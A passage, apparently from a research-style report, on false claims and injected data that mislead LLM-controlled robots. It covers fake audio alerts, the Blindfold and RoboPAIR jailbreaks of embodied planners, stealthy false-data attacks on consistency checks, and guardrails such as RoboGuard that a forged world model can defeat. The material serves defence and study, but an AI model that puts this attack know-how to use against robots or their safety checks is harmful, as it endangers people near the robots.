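|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6 | 69.4 | 96.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.3 | 35.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0 | 45.8 | 90.0 |

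Steinberg and Gal hypothesize that the models treat different alerts as independent reports of one emergency. Treating several alarms as stronger evidence than one is sound safety practice, but here all the alarms came from the same source. The models' written reasoning fits this hypothesis. It referred to two or more kinds of signal in 63% of stops after different alerts and 46% after repeated ones. The state-text study is also consistent with it, because false entries that agreed with each other persuaded planners much more often than false entries that didn't. In the corridor, a map and a cleaning log that both list the floor as dry would look like two sources even if one person had filled in both.

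The alerts didn't become less effective with repetition either. With no defence, Qwen3-VL's stop rate was 87.0% in four-turn conversations, compared with 28.2% in single-turn tests. InternVL's was 78.2%, up from 17.6%. The models could see their earlier replies, and having already reasoned about safety seems to have made them more likely to stop again.

### Telling a robot to doubt what it hears

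The study compared seven system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One was an ordinary home-assistant prompt with no defence, and the other six each added a rule about audio. The table shows the average percentages across the four models for the five most effective alerts. The disruption column averages each model's figure and includes full stops.

| Rule in the system prompt | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
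|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 72 |
| Act only on registered voices | 58 | 70 |
| Check the alert against the camera image | 31 | 50 |
| Slow down and ask the operator | 24 | 53 |
| Reason through a list of checks first | 22 | 42 |
| Ignore warnings and commands in the audio | 12 | 41 |
| Wait for three consistent signals within five seconds | 9 | 41 |

Several rules sharply reduced the number of stops, but much of the disruption continued in other forms. When the prompt told Qwen3-VL to ignore the audio, it stopped in only 10% of trials, but in 88% it acknowledged the alert instead of continuing its task. The model often replied that way even without an alert, and its 98% disruption rate was only 31.5 percentage points higher than its rate with no attack.

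The rule about registered voices failed because the model receives a transcript and can't recognise a voice from text. Checking the camera helped on average but made InternVL worse, as it stopped in 71% of trials with the rule and 45% without it. Waiting for several consistent signals looks good in the table, but it seems risky to rely on because the models responded so strongly to a mixture of false alerts.

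Ignoring the audio had the most serious drawback, because each of the four models then acted on fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. GPT-5-Nano resisted false alerts best, stopping in 1.7% of trials, but it responded to only 0.6% of real ones. Chang and colleagues found that defences against misleading signs likewise made agents miss helpful ones.

Steinberg and Gal also tested whether safety training caused the problem, using a version of Qwen3-VL with much of that training removed. It stopped about as often as the original, in 14.5% of trials compared with 13.8%. Under most of the prompts, it also behaved so erratically that it disrupted its own work in 65% to 95% of trials with no attack. They conclude that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions, though their evidence on this covers one family of models.

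The experiments were all run in simulation, and the defences consisted only of wording in a prompt. The study also covers only false warnings. A false reassurance might work quite differently, because it gives the robot no reason to interrupt what it is doing. The 2.4% stop rate for a spill shows that models can disregard a claimed hazard that isn't in the picture, but not that they would notice a real spill after being told the floor was dry.

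### A wrong answer about a school bus

The best-documented false claim made to a machine outside the laboratory was apparently a mistake by a person whose job was to help it. Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions about what they see to remote staff. For example, Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that Waymo trains the cars to request guidance at a broken traffic light.

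*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there were no crashes.

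The answer was a false claim about the physical context, sent through a channel that Waymo had set up for information of that kind. It contradicted what was plainly visible in daylight and clear weather. Waymo said in 2024 that its software doesn't rely solely on what remote staff tell it and stays in control of the car. In this case the car stopped correctly by itself, then drove off after the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is still unclear how much weight the software gave the answer.

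Waymo cars have passed school buses many other times, and the public accounts don't attribute those incidents to a wrong answer. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the Austin school district documented 19 violations and public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to fix their software. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Because the software had this fault, the wrong answer may have been only part of the reason the car drove on.

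There seems to be no officially confirmed case in which somebody deliberately lied to a robot about its surroundings and it caused harm.

Another Waymo recall concerns flooded roads and did not involve a false statement. On 20 April 2026, an empty car slowed down and then drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The recall documents say that the cars may detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimate that all of them had the fault, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Like the models in EnvTrap, which set off hazards in plain view, the car responded wrongly to information it had. A delivery robot with a correct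 entry for the wet corridor could fail in the same way, by slowing down when it needed to stop.

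## What an attacker has to know to make a false claim dangerous

Most false claims about a floor would do no harm. In the braking example, the delivery robot brakes at 2.0 m/s², which friction can supply on any floor with a μ of at least 2.0/9.81, or about 0.20. If a record gives the floor's μ as 0.8 when the true value is 0.3, the robot still stops in 0.86 m.

Komarraju and colleagues measured five indoor surfaces, and only the soapy concrete, at 0.15, had a friction coefficient below 0.20. If the robot's tyres gripped as well as the researchers' test pad, an attacker could swap the records for the carpet, vinyl, melamine and plain concrete in any order without changing the stopping distance. On the soapy concrete, the robot would need 1.06 m to stop, which is too far if a person is 1.0 m away.

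The threshold also depends on what the robot is doing.

| Manoeuvre | Lowest μ that is enough |
|---|---|
| Braking gently at 0.5 m/s² | 0.05 |
| Stopping from 1.5 m/s within 1.0 m | 0.16 |
| Braking at the full 2.0 m/s² | 0.20 |
| Taking a bend with a radius of 1 m at 1.5 m/s | 0.23 |

On a floor with a friction coefficient (μ) between 0.16 and 0.20, the robot takes longer to stop than it planned but still stops short of the person. At 0.21, it can make the emergency stop as planned but slides in the bend.

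A false value also has to change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot slows down only when its record gives a μ below some threshold θ. A false record then makes it drive too fast only if

true μ < θ ≤ recorded μ

If the true and recorded values are both above θ, the usual speed is safe. If both are below θ, the robot slows down anyway. If only the recorded value is below θ, the robot slows down unnecessarily.

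The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to the danger. With θ at 0.20, recording 0.19 as 0.21 crosses the threshold, but a floor at 0.19 adds only about 4 cm to the stop. Recording 0.8 as 0.3 is a much larger error but has no effect. Recording 0.1 as 0.8 adds almost 60 cm.

### Four kinds of knowledge

An attacker who wants to cause a particular accident has to know which quantity the robot uses, where its safety margin ends, which direction of error is unsafe, and what its other sensors would contradict.

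Many robots don't use the quantity that a false claim describes. If a robot drives at one fixed speed and has no input for friction, a false claim about friction can't affect it. In Spot's hazard service, a false label such as "spill" doesn't change the motion, but a false hazard type does. LANCAR sorts friction into five levels, so a false description has no effect if it leaves the ground's friction at the same level. In the state-text experiments, planners mostly ignored falsehoods placed in the wrong kind of entry.

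The safety margin depends on choices such as the top speed, the braking rate and the size of the protective zone. A stranger can't easily work these out by watching, because the robot rarely comes near the limit in ordinary driving. To find the limit by experiment, an attacker would have to make the robot brake hard on a slippery floor, probably more than once, and people would notice. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* notes that attackers with no inside knowledge depend on trial and error, which is much riskier with a robot in a corridor than with a chatbot.

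The unsafe direction is obvious for a floor, where overstating the grip is dangerous and understating it mostly wastes time. It is less obvious for a robot carrying vaccines in a cooled box. If the software underestimates the box's temperature, the vaccines get too warm, and if it overestimates the temperature, it may freeze them, which ruins many vaccines.

A well-chosen false claim can still fail if something exposes it in time. In the corridor, a camera image of the water, a warning from another robot or a nurse who sees the puddle could do so. The robot will also detect the error through its own wheels, but possibly not until it is sliding.

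*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* sorts attackers by how much they know about the robot's software. White-box attackers know everything about it, gray-box attackers know part of it, and black-box attackers can only speak or type to the robot. This scale is different from the four kinds of knowledge above, because a black-box attacker in the corridor can see that the floor is wet, while an engineer with full access to the software may not know that.

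### False readings that agree with each other

Power-grid researchers have worked out exactly when false data can pass a consistency check. A grid's control centre estimates the grid's state from many meter readings and checks whether the readings fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can alter the readings without making them fit any worse.

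In the simplified model they studied, the readings z depend on the state x through the equation

z = Hx + e

where H is a matrix that describes the layout and electrical properties of the grid, and e is measurement error. The software finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates what the meters should have read in that state, Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the actual readings are too far from this.

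Suppose an attacker adds a set of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some c, the estimated state moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the mismatch is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The mismatch is exactly the same as it was before the attack, so the alarm doesn't go off. The false readings match a state the grid could be in but isn't.

The vaccine box is a smaller example. It has two thermometers and one true temperature, so H is a column of two ones. The thermometers read 5.1 and 4.9 °C, and the software estimates 5.0 °C. The software raises an alarm if the readings differ by more than 1 degree, which for two thermometers is the same kind of check as the grid's. An attacker adds 6 degrees to both readings, making them 11.1 and 10.9 °C. They still differ by 0.2 degrees, so no alarm sounds, and the software now estimates 11.0 °C. If it cools the box until the estimate is back at 5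 °C, the real temperature will be about −1 °C.

Now suppose the attacker can't write to the second thermometer. A perfectly hidden attack has to add the same false amount to both readings, so it is no longer possible. Adding 6 degrees to the first thermometer alone makes the readings differ by 6.2 degrees and sets off the alarm. The check tolerates some error, so the attacker can still raise the first reading to 5.9 °C without setting off the alarm, but this moves the estimate by only 0.4 degrees.

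Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find a hidden attack. For the two thermometers, that means controlling both. With a single thermometer, m − n is zero, so controlling that one is enough. Likewise, if a corridor's condition appears in only one log, an attacker who controls that log can enter any value without creating an inconsistency.

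Having many meters doesn't necessarily protect a power grid from false readings. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to alter only 10 of them to put a chosen error into one state variable. This is probably because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby parts of the grid, so only a few readings can conflict with a false value for any one part.

*Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) gives the condition in a form that is easier to apply to a robot. A hidden attack is possible only if the sensors the attacker can't alter are too few to determine the state by themselves. Before the robot reaches the wet patch, its own sensors usually can't determine the friction coefficient μ, so a false log entry about μ passes a consistency check. Once the wheels slide, the sensors can determine μ, and the same entry fails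 the check.

An uncompromised sensor also helps only if the software uses its reading. Suppose the vaccine box has three thermometers, and an attacker makes two of them read 11 °C while the third correctly reads 5 °C. The average is 9 °C, which is 4 degrees from the correct reading but only 2 from the false ones. Software that discards the reading furthest from the average will therefore discard the correct one and keep two false readings that agree.

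Kim, Tong and Thomas call this a data framing attack. In simulation, it badly distorted the estimated state of a small grid where a fully hidden attack was impossible. A robot with two false records of a dry floor and one camera image of a puddle could likewise reject the image if its software settled disagreements by majority.

The grid mathematics applies only loosely to a robot whose planner is a language model, because the planner doesn't solve equations for the state of the floor and may have no alarm. But agreement among the altered entries seems to matter to planners too, judging by the state-text experiments that dropped the requirement that the entries match.

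### Learning the pattern from the data

Liu, Ning and Reiter thought their attack would be hard to carry out. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures and is normally available only at the control centre. The attacker also has to alter meters, many of which are in protected places, and an experienced operator might still notice something odd.

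Kim, Tong and Thomas weakened the first of these obstacles by showing that an attacker doesn't need H itself, only the set of patterns that genuine readings can form. They also showed that the attacker can estimate this set from past readings. For example, somebody who watched the thermometers for a week, without knowing that they were in the same box, would see them rise and fall together by the same amount, and would then know enough to choose false readings that agree.

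Kim, Tong and Thomas tested attacks based on 1,000 past observations on two simulated grids. These attacks distorted the estimated state about as much as attacks based on full knowledge of H. On the larger grid, the attacker needed to observe only about 2% of the sensors. The simulations assumed that the grid's state varied randomly around a fixed operating point, which is simpler than a real grid whose layout changes. They conclude that operators should protect readings from eavesdropping as well as from alteration.

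Later work examines how little an attacker needs to know. *Can Attackers with Limited Information Exploit Historical Data* (2017) considers an attacker who knows only one part of a power grid and fills in the rest from old data. It reports that this attacker can overload power lines even when the filled-in information is inaccurate.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, found the minimum an attacker has to know to construct every hidden attack in the simplified model when the meters measure the flow along each line. The attacker has to know which lines form closed loops and the relative electrical properties of the lines in each loop, because the flows around a loop constrain one another and a false flow in one line has to match the others. The attacker doesn't need to know the properties of a line that isn't part of any loop, because its flow has no such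 constraint.

They also recovered this structure from readings alone in a simulated grid with 186 lines. It matched the true structure by more than 99% when noise in the readings was up to about 6%, and by about 91% at 10% noise. For the more realistic alternating-current model, their method needed the grid's layout to start with, and they describe learning everything from readings alone as an open problem.

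A false claim can also pass a check without doing any damage. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) argues that researchers should judge an attack by both its stealth and its effect. It also warns that studies overstate what attackers can do if they ignore the need for altered readings to fit the unaltered ones that the control centre still receives. A false friction coefficient of 0.3 for a floor whose real value is 0.8 would go undetected but be useless to an attacker.

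For a robot, the equivalent of past readings is the building's own data. An attacker who could read the cleaning logs, the shared map and the robots' speeds for a few weeks could learn which records normally change together after a corridor is mopped. These records wouldn't show where the robot's safety margin ends, because robots that never slip produce no data about the conditions that would make them slip.

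### Understanding the whole process

In industrial security, a broader version of this knowledge is called "process comprehension", meaning an understanding of the components and characteristics that let a plant deliver its service safely. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) coined the term in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* to help explain why industrial control systems seem both easy and nearly impossible to attack.

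Researchers built a small rig with two water tanks and ordinary industrial equipment, and imagined an attacker who wanted to overfill the second tank unnoticed. Even on this rig, no single source of information was enough. Depending on where the attacker got the control program, it might lack the labels that identify each valve. The piping diagram showed check valves, which physically stop water flowing the wrong way and often don't appear in a control program. A separate level sensor on the first tank reported to remote staff, so a false display on the local operator's screen would not have hidden the attack from them.

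Green, Krotofil and Abbasi conclude that an attacker without detailed knowledge of the plant is unlikely to achieve more than obvious disruption that staff notice at once. The attacker would also have to research each plant from scratch, because even two similar water works differ in scale, equipment and settings. Operators also learn about problems from people. The attackers who targeted Ukraine's power grid blocked the phone lines that customers used to report problems.

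The rig shows how much information an attacker needs for a quiet, targeted attack, but not how often real attackers have failed because they lacked it. The researchers also knew the rig well because they had built it.

Attacking a delivery robot would probably take less research than attacking a waterworks. A manufacturer may sell the same robot to hundreds of hospitals, so what an attacker learned about its braking in one would largely apply in the others, unless the owners had changed the settings. Local facts are also easier to get. A hospital visitor can see when the cleaner comes, where the corridor bends and how fast the robot drives, whereas few outsiders can see the valves in a waterworks.

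### Harm without expertise

Some false claims cause trouble even when the attacker knows almost nothing. In Steinberg and Gal's study, short false alarms were enough to stop a simulated home robot. The attacker didn't need to know about any threshold, because the alarms relied on a response that designers deliberately build into many robots. Stopping the robot doesn't depend on particular conditions in the room, and the attacker doesn't mind if everybody notices.

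Honest mistakes are a harder counterexample, because they can cause the same accident as a skilled attack. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals wasn't trying to find the limits of its software. If people make enough mistakes, some are likely to exceed the safety margin even if nobody making them knows where it ends.

Suppose one record in 100 is wrong and one floor in 50 is dangerously slippery. If the two are unrelated, one record in 5,000 is wrong about a dangerous floor. A fleet of 100 robots that each consult 50 records a day would use such a record about once a day, though most of those trips would still end safely because nobody steps in front of the robot. In practice the risk is probably higher, because a log is most likely to be out of date just after somebody has mopped, when the floor is wet.

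An attacker who could list every floor in a building as dry wouldn't need to know which ones were wet. Similarly, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that in power grids it is easier to cause some error than to put a chosen error in a chosen place.

So an attacker needs all four kinds of knowledge only to cause a particular, unexpected accident at a chosen place. Disruption and occasional accidents at places nobody chose require much less knowledge. An operator who assumes that attackers lack the expertise to cause a targeted accident still has to deal with the other two harms.

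### Whether AI models supply the missing knowledge

An attacker without engineering knowledge might now ask an AI model for help. The best evidence comes from Blindfold, the attack system in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*. It uses an AI model on the attacker's own computer to plan requests that look harmless but lead a robot to do physical damage.

In preliminary tests, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to a simulated home robot with Llama 3.1 8B as its planner. For every type of harm, fewer than 55% of the plain requests got past the model's safeguards, and fewer than 30% of those had the intended physical result. When the researchers disguised the requests by hand, many more got past the safeguards, but far fewer had the intended physical result. The researchers suspect that people misjudged what the robot could do in its surroundings. Extra steps that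 hid the intent better also tended to prevent that result.

The full system's attack success rates were up to 53% higher than those of earlier attacks, and its task success rates were up to 68% higher. But the AI model didn't supply all the physical knowledge. Ordinary rule-based software checked whether each action was possible, and the researchers assumed that the attacker could observe the place beforehand and that its layout would stay the same for a while. Friction can change quickly, since a freshly mopped floor may be dry in half an hour. Blindfold also relies on harmful requests rather than false claims. It has to get a sequence of actions right, but it doesn't have to find the friction coefficient μ below which a robot can't stop in time.

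Benchmarks of physical understanding suggest that general-purpose models are better at predicting consequences than the models that drive robots. In EnvTrap, an off-the-shelf guard model blocked most of the hazards that the robot models would have caused. An attacker's model might likewise predict an accident that the robot's model would not.

But none of these benchmarks tests whether a model can find a particular robot's braking limit. A current model can easily do the arithmetic once it has the numbers. It can also work out which direction of error is unsafe, since even GPT-4o lowered its friction estimates for wet floors in Peng and colleagues' tests, and it can search a manufacturer's documentation for the settings a robot uses. It can't deduce the speed limit one hospital has set, whether the corridor is wet this morning, or who else is reporting on the floor's condition. AI models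 therefore probably make general knowledge easy to get but leave local knowledge about as hard to get as before.

### Writing a realistic test

People who test robots need the same four kinds of knowledge, because every robot will pass a test built on a false claim that could never matter. For example, the delivery robot would show no difference in stopping distance on any of the floors that Peng and colleagues simulated, since all had far more grip than the robot's threshold of 0.20.

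Unlike most attackers, a tester can get the robot's braking rate, top speed and protective zone size from the developer. For the corridor, the tester could list the floor as dry and set its true μ to 0.10 in some runs and 0.30 in others. If the robot also fails to stop in time at 0.30, lack of grip can't be the reason, and the false entry may have disturbed the planner in some other way. In a few runs, the tester should list a dry floor as wet to measure how much time the robot wastes.

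The other records in the test should agree with the false one, as if one person had filled them all in. If a robot catches a lie only because the tester forgot to change the map, the test doesn't show that the robot would catch a careful liar.

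## Testing claims and limiting what they can change

A careful attacker makes every record of the floor agree, so a robot can't detect the lie by comparing them. The robot can measure the floor, and its designers can limit how much a claim can change if the robot hasn't checked it by measurement.

### How much a claim is worth

Suppose 5% of the floors in a hospital are wet at any time, and somebody tells the robot that the floor ahead is dry. What the robot should make of this depends on how often that person would call a wet floor dry (w) and how often they would call a dry floor dry (d):

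chance that the floor is wet = 0.05w / (0.05w + 0.95d)

A truthful speaker might call a dry floor dry 98% of the time and, by mistake, call a wet floor dry 2% of the time. A report of "dry" from this speaker cuts the chance of a wet floor from 5% to about 0.1%. A hostile speaker says "dry" whether the floor is wet or dry, so the chance stays at 5%.

The same formula works for a grip test. Suppose wet floors pass the test 10% of the time and dry floors pass it 95% of the time. A pass then cuts the chance that the floor is wet to about 0.6%.

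| What the robot learns | How often on a wet floor | How often on a dry floor | Chance that the floor is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful speaker says "dry" | 2% | 98% | 0.1% |
| A hostile speaker says "dry" | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| A speaker says "dry", and one speaker in ten is hostile | 12% | 98% | 0.6% |
| The floor passes the grip test | 10% | 95% | 0.6% |
| The floor fails the grip test | 90% | 5% | 49% |

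If one speaker in ten is hostile, a claim is about as informative as a grip test. Engineers can measure the test's error rates by running it on floors whose condition they know, but the robot can't know the share of hostile speakers. An attacker can also choose to speak only when the floor is wet. If one "dry" report in 50 comes from such an attacker, at least 2% of the floors reported as dry are wet, about 20 times the rate for truthful speakers.

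About half the floors that fail the test are dry, so if the robot stopped after every failure, about half of its stops would be needless. If it only slowed down, a wrong result would delay it by a few seconds. Repeating the test on the same patch helps less than it would if the results were independent, because a dry spot in a wet corridor will pass every time.

### Recording where a claim came from

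A robot can weigh a claim by its source only if the claim comes with a record of that source. The survey by Liu and colleagues proposes that every item of information should carry its source, the source's authority, a timestamp, evidence that nobody has altered it, and a list of what it may influence. Then text on a wall could help the robot understand a scene but couldn't override the user's goal, and another robot's report couldn't change a shared map without independent confirmation.

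Information-flow control is a long-standing computer security method for this. Software labels data and checks the labels whenever the data is about to affect something important. *SPA* (2026), which applies the method to language-model agents, distinguishes labels for secrecy from labels for integrity, meaning how trustworthy the data is. Under the integrity rule, low-integrity data should not influence an action that needs high-integrity inputs. In the corridor, driving at 1.5 m/s would be such an action, and an unsigned entry in a cleaning log would be low-integrity data.

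Developers have built several agents on this idea. In the dual-model pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed, one language model can act but never reads untrusted data. A second model reads that data but can't act, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that it can only return values. This would keep the robot from taking orders from a sign, but the second model could still read the log and return the value "dry", which the first model's plan would then use to pick a speed.

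Two later systems, FIDES and CaMeL, come closer to what a robot needs. According to *SPA*, FIDES keeps a combined label for everything the planner has read and checks each action against it. CaMeL attaches a record of origin to each value, so a robot's software could refuse any speed above a safe limit if the floor condition used to choose it came only from the log. With a single combined label, one untrusted sign would lower the label for everything the planner did afterwards. A hospital robot sees signs and hears voices on every trip, so it would work under the lowest label almost all the time.

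*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets out three conditions for a secure agent. One is that every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The robot meets this condition even when it slides, because a nurse did ask for the delivery. Another is that the agent's judgment must not change when somebody alters something irrelevant to the task, but the state of the floor is relevant. Only the remaining condition, that the data in an action's settings must come from a permitted source, would catch the false entry.

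The evidence for these designs comes from software agents facing attacks that inject orders. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), for example, describes a test suite of 21 tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, with five injection attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports strong results for CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks, but warns that information-flow systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable. Robot designers would face the same pressure, because a robot that ignored every unsigned statement would be hard to work with.

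Labels also record where a claim came from, not whether it is true. They would keep a stranger's note out of the cleaning log, but not a tired cleaner's mistake or an entry that an attacker made with the cleaner's password. A label would not have exposed the remote assistant's wrong answer to the Waymo car about the school bus, because the car was meant to ask that assistant.

So the limits on what a claim can change matter at least as much as the labels. A set of limits for the corridor might look like this:

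| Source | What it can change without a check | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor's remark or a sign about the floor | Slow the robot down | Raise its speed or erase a warning |
| The cleaning log | Slow the robot down and mark a wet patch on its map | Raise its speed or erase somebody else's warning |
| Another robot's report | Slow the robot down | Edit the shared map |
| The robot's own grip test | Raise the speed on the tested patch for a short time | Raise the speed on the next patch |
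| The operator | Set the task and the route | Set the floor's friction above the tested value |

It isn't obvious where to apply these limits in a vision-language-action model, because it has no separate speed setting that software could trace back to the log. Designers who use such models have to limit the robot's motion instead.

### More careful, never less

Under the limits in the table, an unchecked claim may make the robot more careful but never less careful. Railway signalling has long worked in a similar way. If the electrical circuit that detects trains breaks, the signal turns red, so a fault can delay a train but shouldn't send it into an occupied stretch of track.

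For friction, the robot's software could apply the rule with one line of arithmetic:

μ used = min(μ claimed, max(μ assumed, μ tested))

Here μ assumed is the value for a floor the robot hasn't tested, μ tested is the grip its own test has confirmed, and μ claimed is the lowest value anyone has reported. Suppose the assumed value is 0.1. If someone claims the floor is dry, with a μ of 0.8, the robot still uses 0.1. If it then brakes hard at low speed without slipping and confirms a μ of at least 0.21, it uses 0.21, which is enough for its full braking rate. If someone reports ice, with a μ of 0.05, it uses 0.05 immediately.

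The rule protects the robot only if the assumed value is cautious. If the assumed value were Spot's default friction hint of 0.8, a robot without a warning would drive onto the wet floor at full speed. The rule would still prevent a false claim that the floor is dry from cancelling a true warning. An entry that clears earlier hazards, like the one Spot accepts, would need a supporting measurement.

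Warnings about wet floors have to end at some point, or every corridor would eventually be recorded as wet. A timer is the simplest way to end them, but it makes the robot less cautious without evidence that the floor has dried, so it breaks the rule. If the robot assumes a cautious value for untested floors, warnings can expire safely, because it only goes back to treating the floor as untested.

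The rule's main drawback is that it discards good evidence. In the probability example, a truthful speaker's "dry" was more informative than a grip test, but the one-way rule gives it no weight. A hospital could exempt reports from named staff, who are mostly truthful, but that would give attackers a reason to steal their accounts.

### A speed limit for the worst plausible floor

A designer can also keep the floor's recorded condition out of the safety calculation altogether. A safety filter is software that sits between the planner and the motors, checks each command, and replaces the dangerous ones. It usually works from a quantity that has to stay at or above zero. For the delivery robot, this quantity could be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

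margin = D − (v·t + v²/(2a))

D is the distance to the nearest person, which a laser scanner measures, and the remaining terms give the stopping distance from the braking example. The filter lets the robot drive at speed v only if the margin would not fall below zero.

The deceleration a depends on the floor, so the filter needs a value for μ. With a person 1.0 m away and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the margin is +0.14 m if μ is 0.8 and −0.45 m if μ is 0.1. If the filter reads μ from the same state text as the planner, the false entry makes it accept a dangerous command. If its designers instead fix μ at the lowest value the robot could plausibly meet, no claim can change the result.

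With μ fixed at 0.1, the robot has to keep to about 1.2 m/s to stop within 1.0 m, about 19% below its usual speed. Straight stretches then take about 23% longer, or an extra 3 seconds in a 20 m corridor. The choice of worst floor makes a large difference to the cost:

| Worst floor the filter assumes | Highest speed that allows a stop within 1.0 m | Reduction from 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| μ of 0.15 | 1.45 m/s | 4% |
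| μ of 0.10 | 1.22 m/s | 19% |
| μ of 0.10, with a 15% margin on the distance | 1.12 m/s | 25% |
| μ of 0.05 | 0.90 m/s | 40% |
| μ of 0.10, going down a 1-in-12 ramp | 0.54 m/s | 64% |

The NTSB recommended the 15% margin for runways after the Midway accident. The ramp is as steep as many building codes allow for wheelchairs. Gravity cancels most of the grip on the ramp, so a robot that entered it at the level-floor limit of 1.2 m/s would need more than 4.5 m to stop. A filter that assumed the worst friction but a level floor would fail there. The filter would also need a lower speed limit for tight bends.

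Measurements don't determine which worst case to choose. Komarraju and colleagues measured an average friction coefficient of 0.15 for soapy concrete, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The usual practice of subtracting two standard deviations from the average would give a value just below zero. Somebody therefore has to decide which floors the robot must be able to handle and which ones the hospital must keep it off.

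The designers could keep the speed at 1.5 m/s and make the robot start braking when a person is 1.45 m away, but it would then stop for more people who are only walking past. They could also let it return to 1.5 m/s after passing a grip test, though this rarely saves much time in a short corridor. The test requires slowing gently from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s, braking hard, and speeding up again, which adds about 2.6 seconds, nearly as much as driving the whole 20 m at the lower limit would add.

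Independent limits matter most when a learned model chooses the motion. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took limits from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. The limits covered the distance between a person and a dangerous tool, the speed of the arm and the objects it moves, and contact with forbidden objects. When the researchers altered the camera images that two robot-control models received, the robots broke the limits in 50% to 67% of attacks, depending on the kind of violation. A filter that enforced the same limits using sensors other than the attacked cameras might have blocked those motions.

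Filters of this kind are a popular defence. Of the 61 defence records Liu and colleagues collected, 46 protect the interface where a plan becomes an action, and only eight protect the robot's picture of the world. They warn that checks on actions can miss a forged picture, and that relying only on such checks can increase false stops. The worst-floor limit prevents a forged picture from affecting stopping distance, because it uses only a speed and a measured distance. It offers no such protection against false claims about what is in a bottle or whether a wire is live.

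### RoboGuard and its picture of the scene

Some guardrails check a plan against the robot's full model of its surroundings, which lets them catch dangers that a speed limit can't. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RoboGuard. Its designers give it general rules in plain language, such as not to harm anyone, and a list of the robot's functions. While the robot works, a second language model reads these rules together with the robot's world model, a map of nearby objects and places. This second model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't reach it.

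The second model reasons through each rule and writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. For example, the model may write that the robot must never go to the position of a person shown on the map, or that a robot that enters a doorway shown there must leave at once. Ordinary software then translates the planner's plan into the same language and checks it step by step. If the plan breaks a constraint, RoboGuard returns a plan that satisfies the constraints.

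Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a GPT-4o planner with 70 harmful requests, including requests to block an emergency exit and to knock a shelf onto someone. They ran each request in three kinds of simulated surroundings. With attack prompts from the automated jailbreaking method RoboPAIR, the planner carried out 92.3% of the harmful requests without the guardrail and 2.3% with it. When the attack could adapt to the guardrail and see both its internal state and the world model, the planner carried out 5.2%. The robot still completed all ten of its safe tasks.

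In 35 harmful cases on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR prompts succeeded every time without the RoboGuard guardrail and never with it. RoboGuard needs one model query per check, while attackers needed about 15 queries to build a prompt. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.8% of the time without RoboGuard's step-by-step reasoning and 4.3% with it.

These results concern harmful requests, and even the strongest attacker in the tests could see the world model but not change it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised world model would lead RoboGuard to write the wrong constraints. In one of their trials, they told a robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no person at first, so RoboGuard had no constraint to write. It blocked the plan only after the robot's mapping software had detected a person and added them to the map. If an attacker had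 kept that entry out, RoboGuard would have approved the collision.

In the corridor, RoboGuard would rely on the map entry listing the floor as dry. One of its test rules was to stay away from hazardous areas, but a dry floor isn't hazardous, so the formal check would apply the rule correctly and still approve an unsafe plan. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes this as a false appearance of safety, and recommends that studies report whether a "separate" checker uses the same model or state data as the planner. In RoboGuard's tests, the checker and the planner both used GPT-4o and the same map.

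Even a true entry wouldn't fully solve the problem. RoboGuard's constraints limit which places the robot visits and in what order, so it could ban the wet corridor but not slow the robot to 1.2 m/s. Ravichandran and colleagues recognise that temporal logic may not suit systems where continuous motion is critical to safety, and suggest that designers could substitute another formal method. Combining RoboGuard with a speed limit set for the worst floor seems the natural choice, since each covers dangers the other misses.

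### Checks between machines

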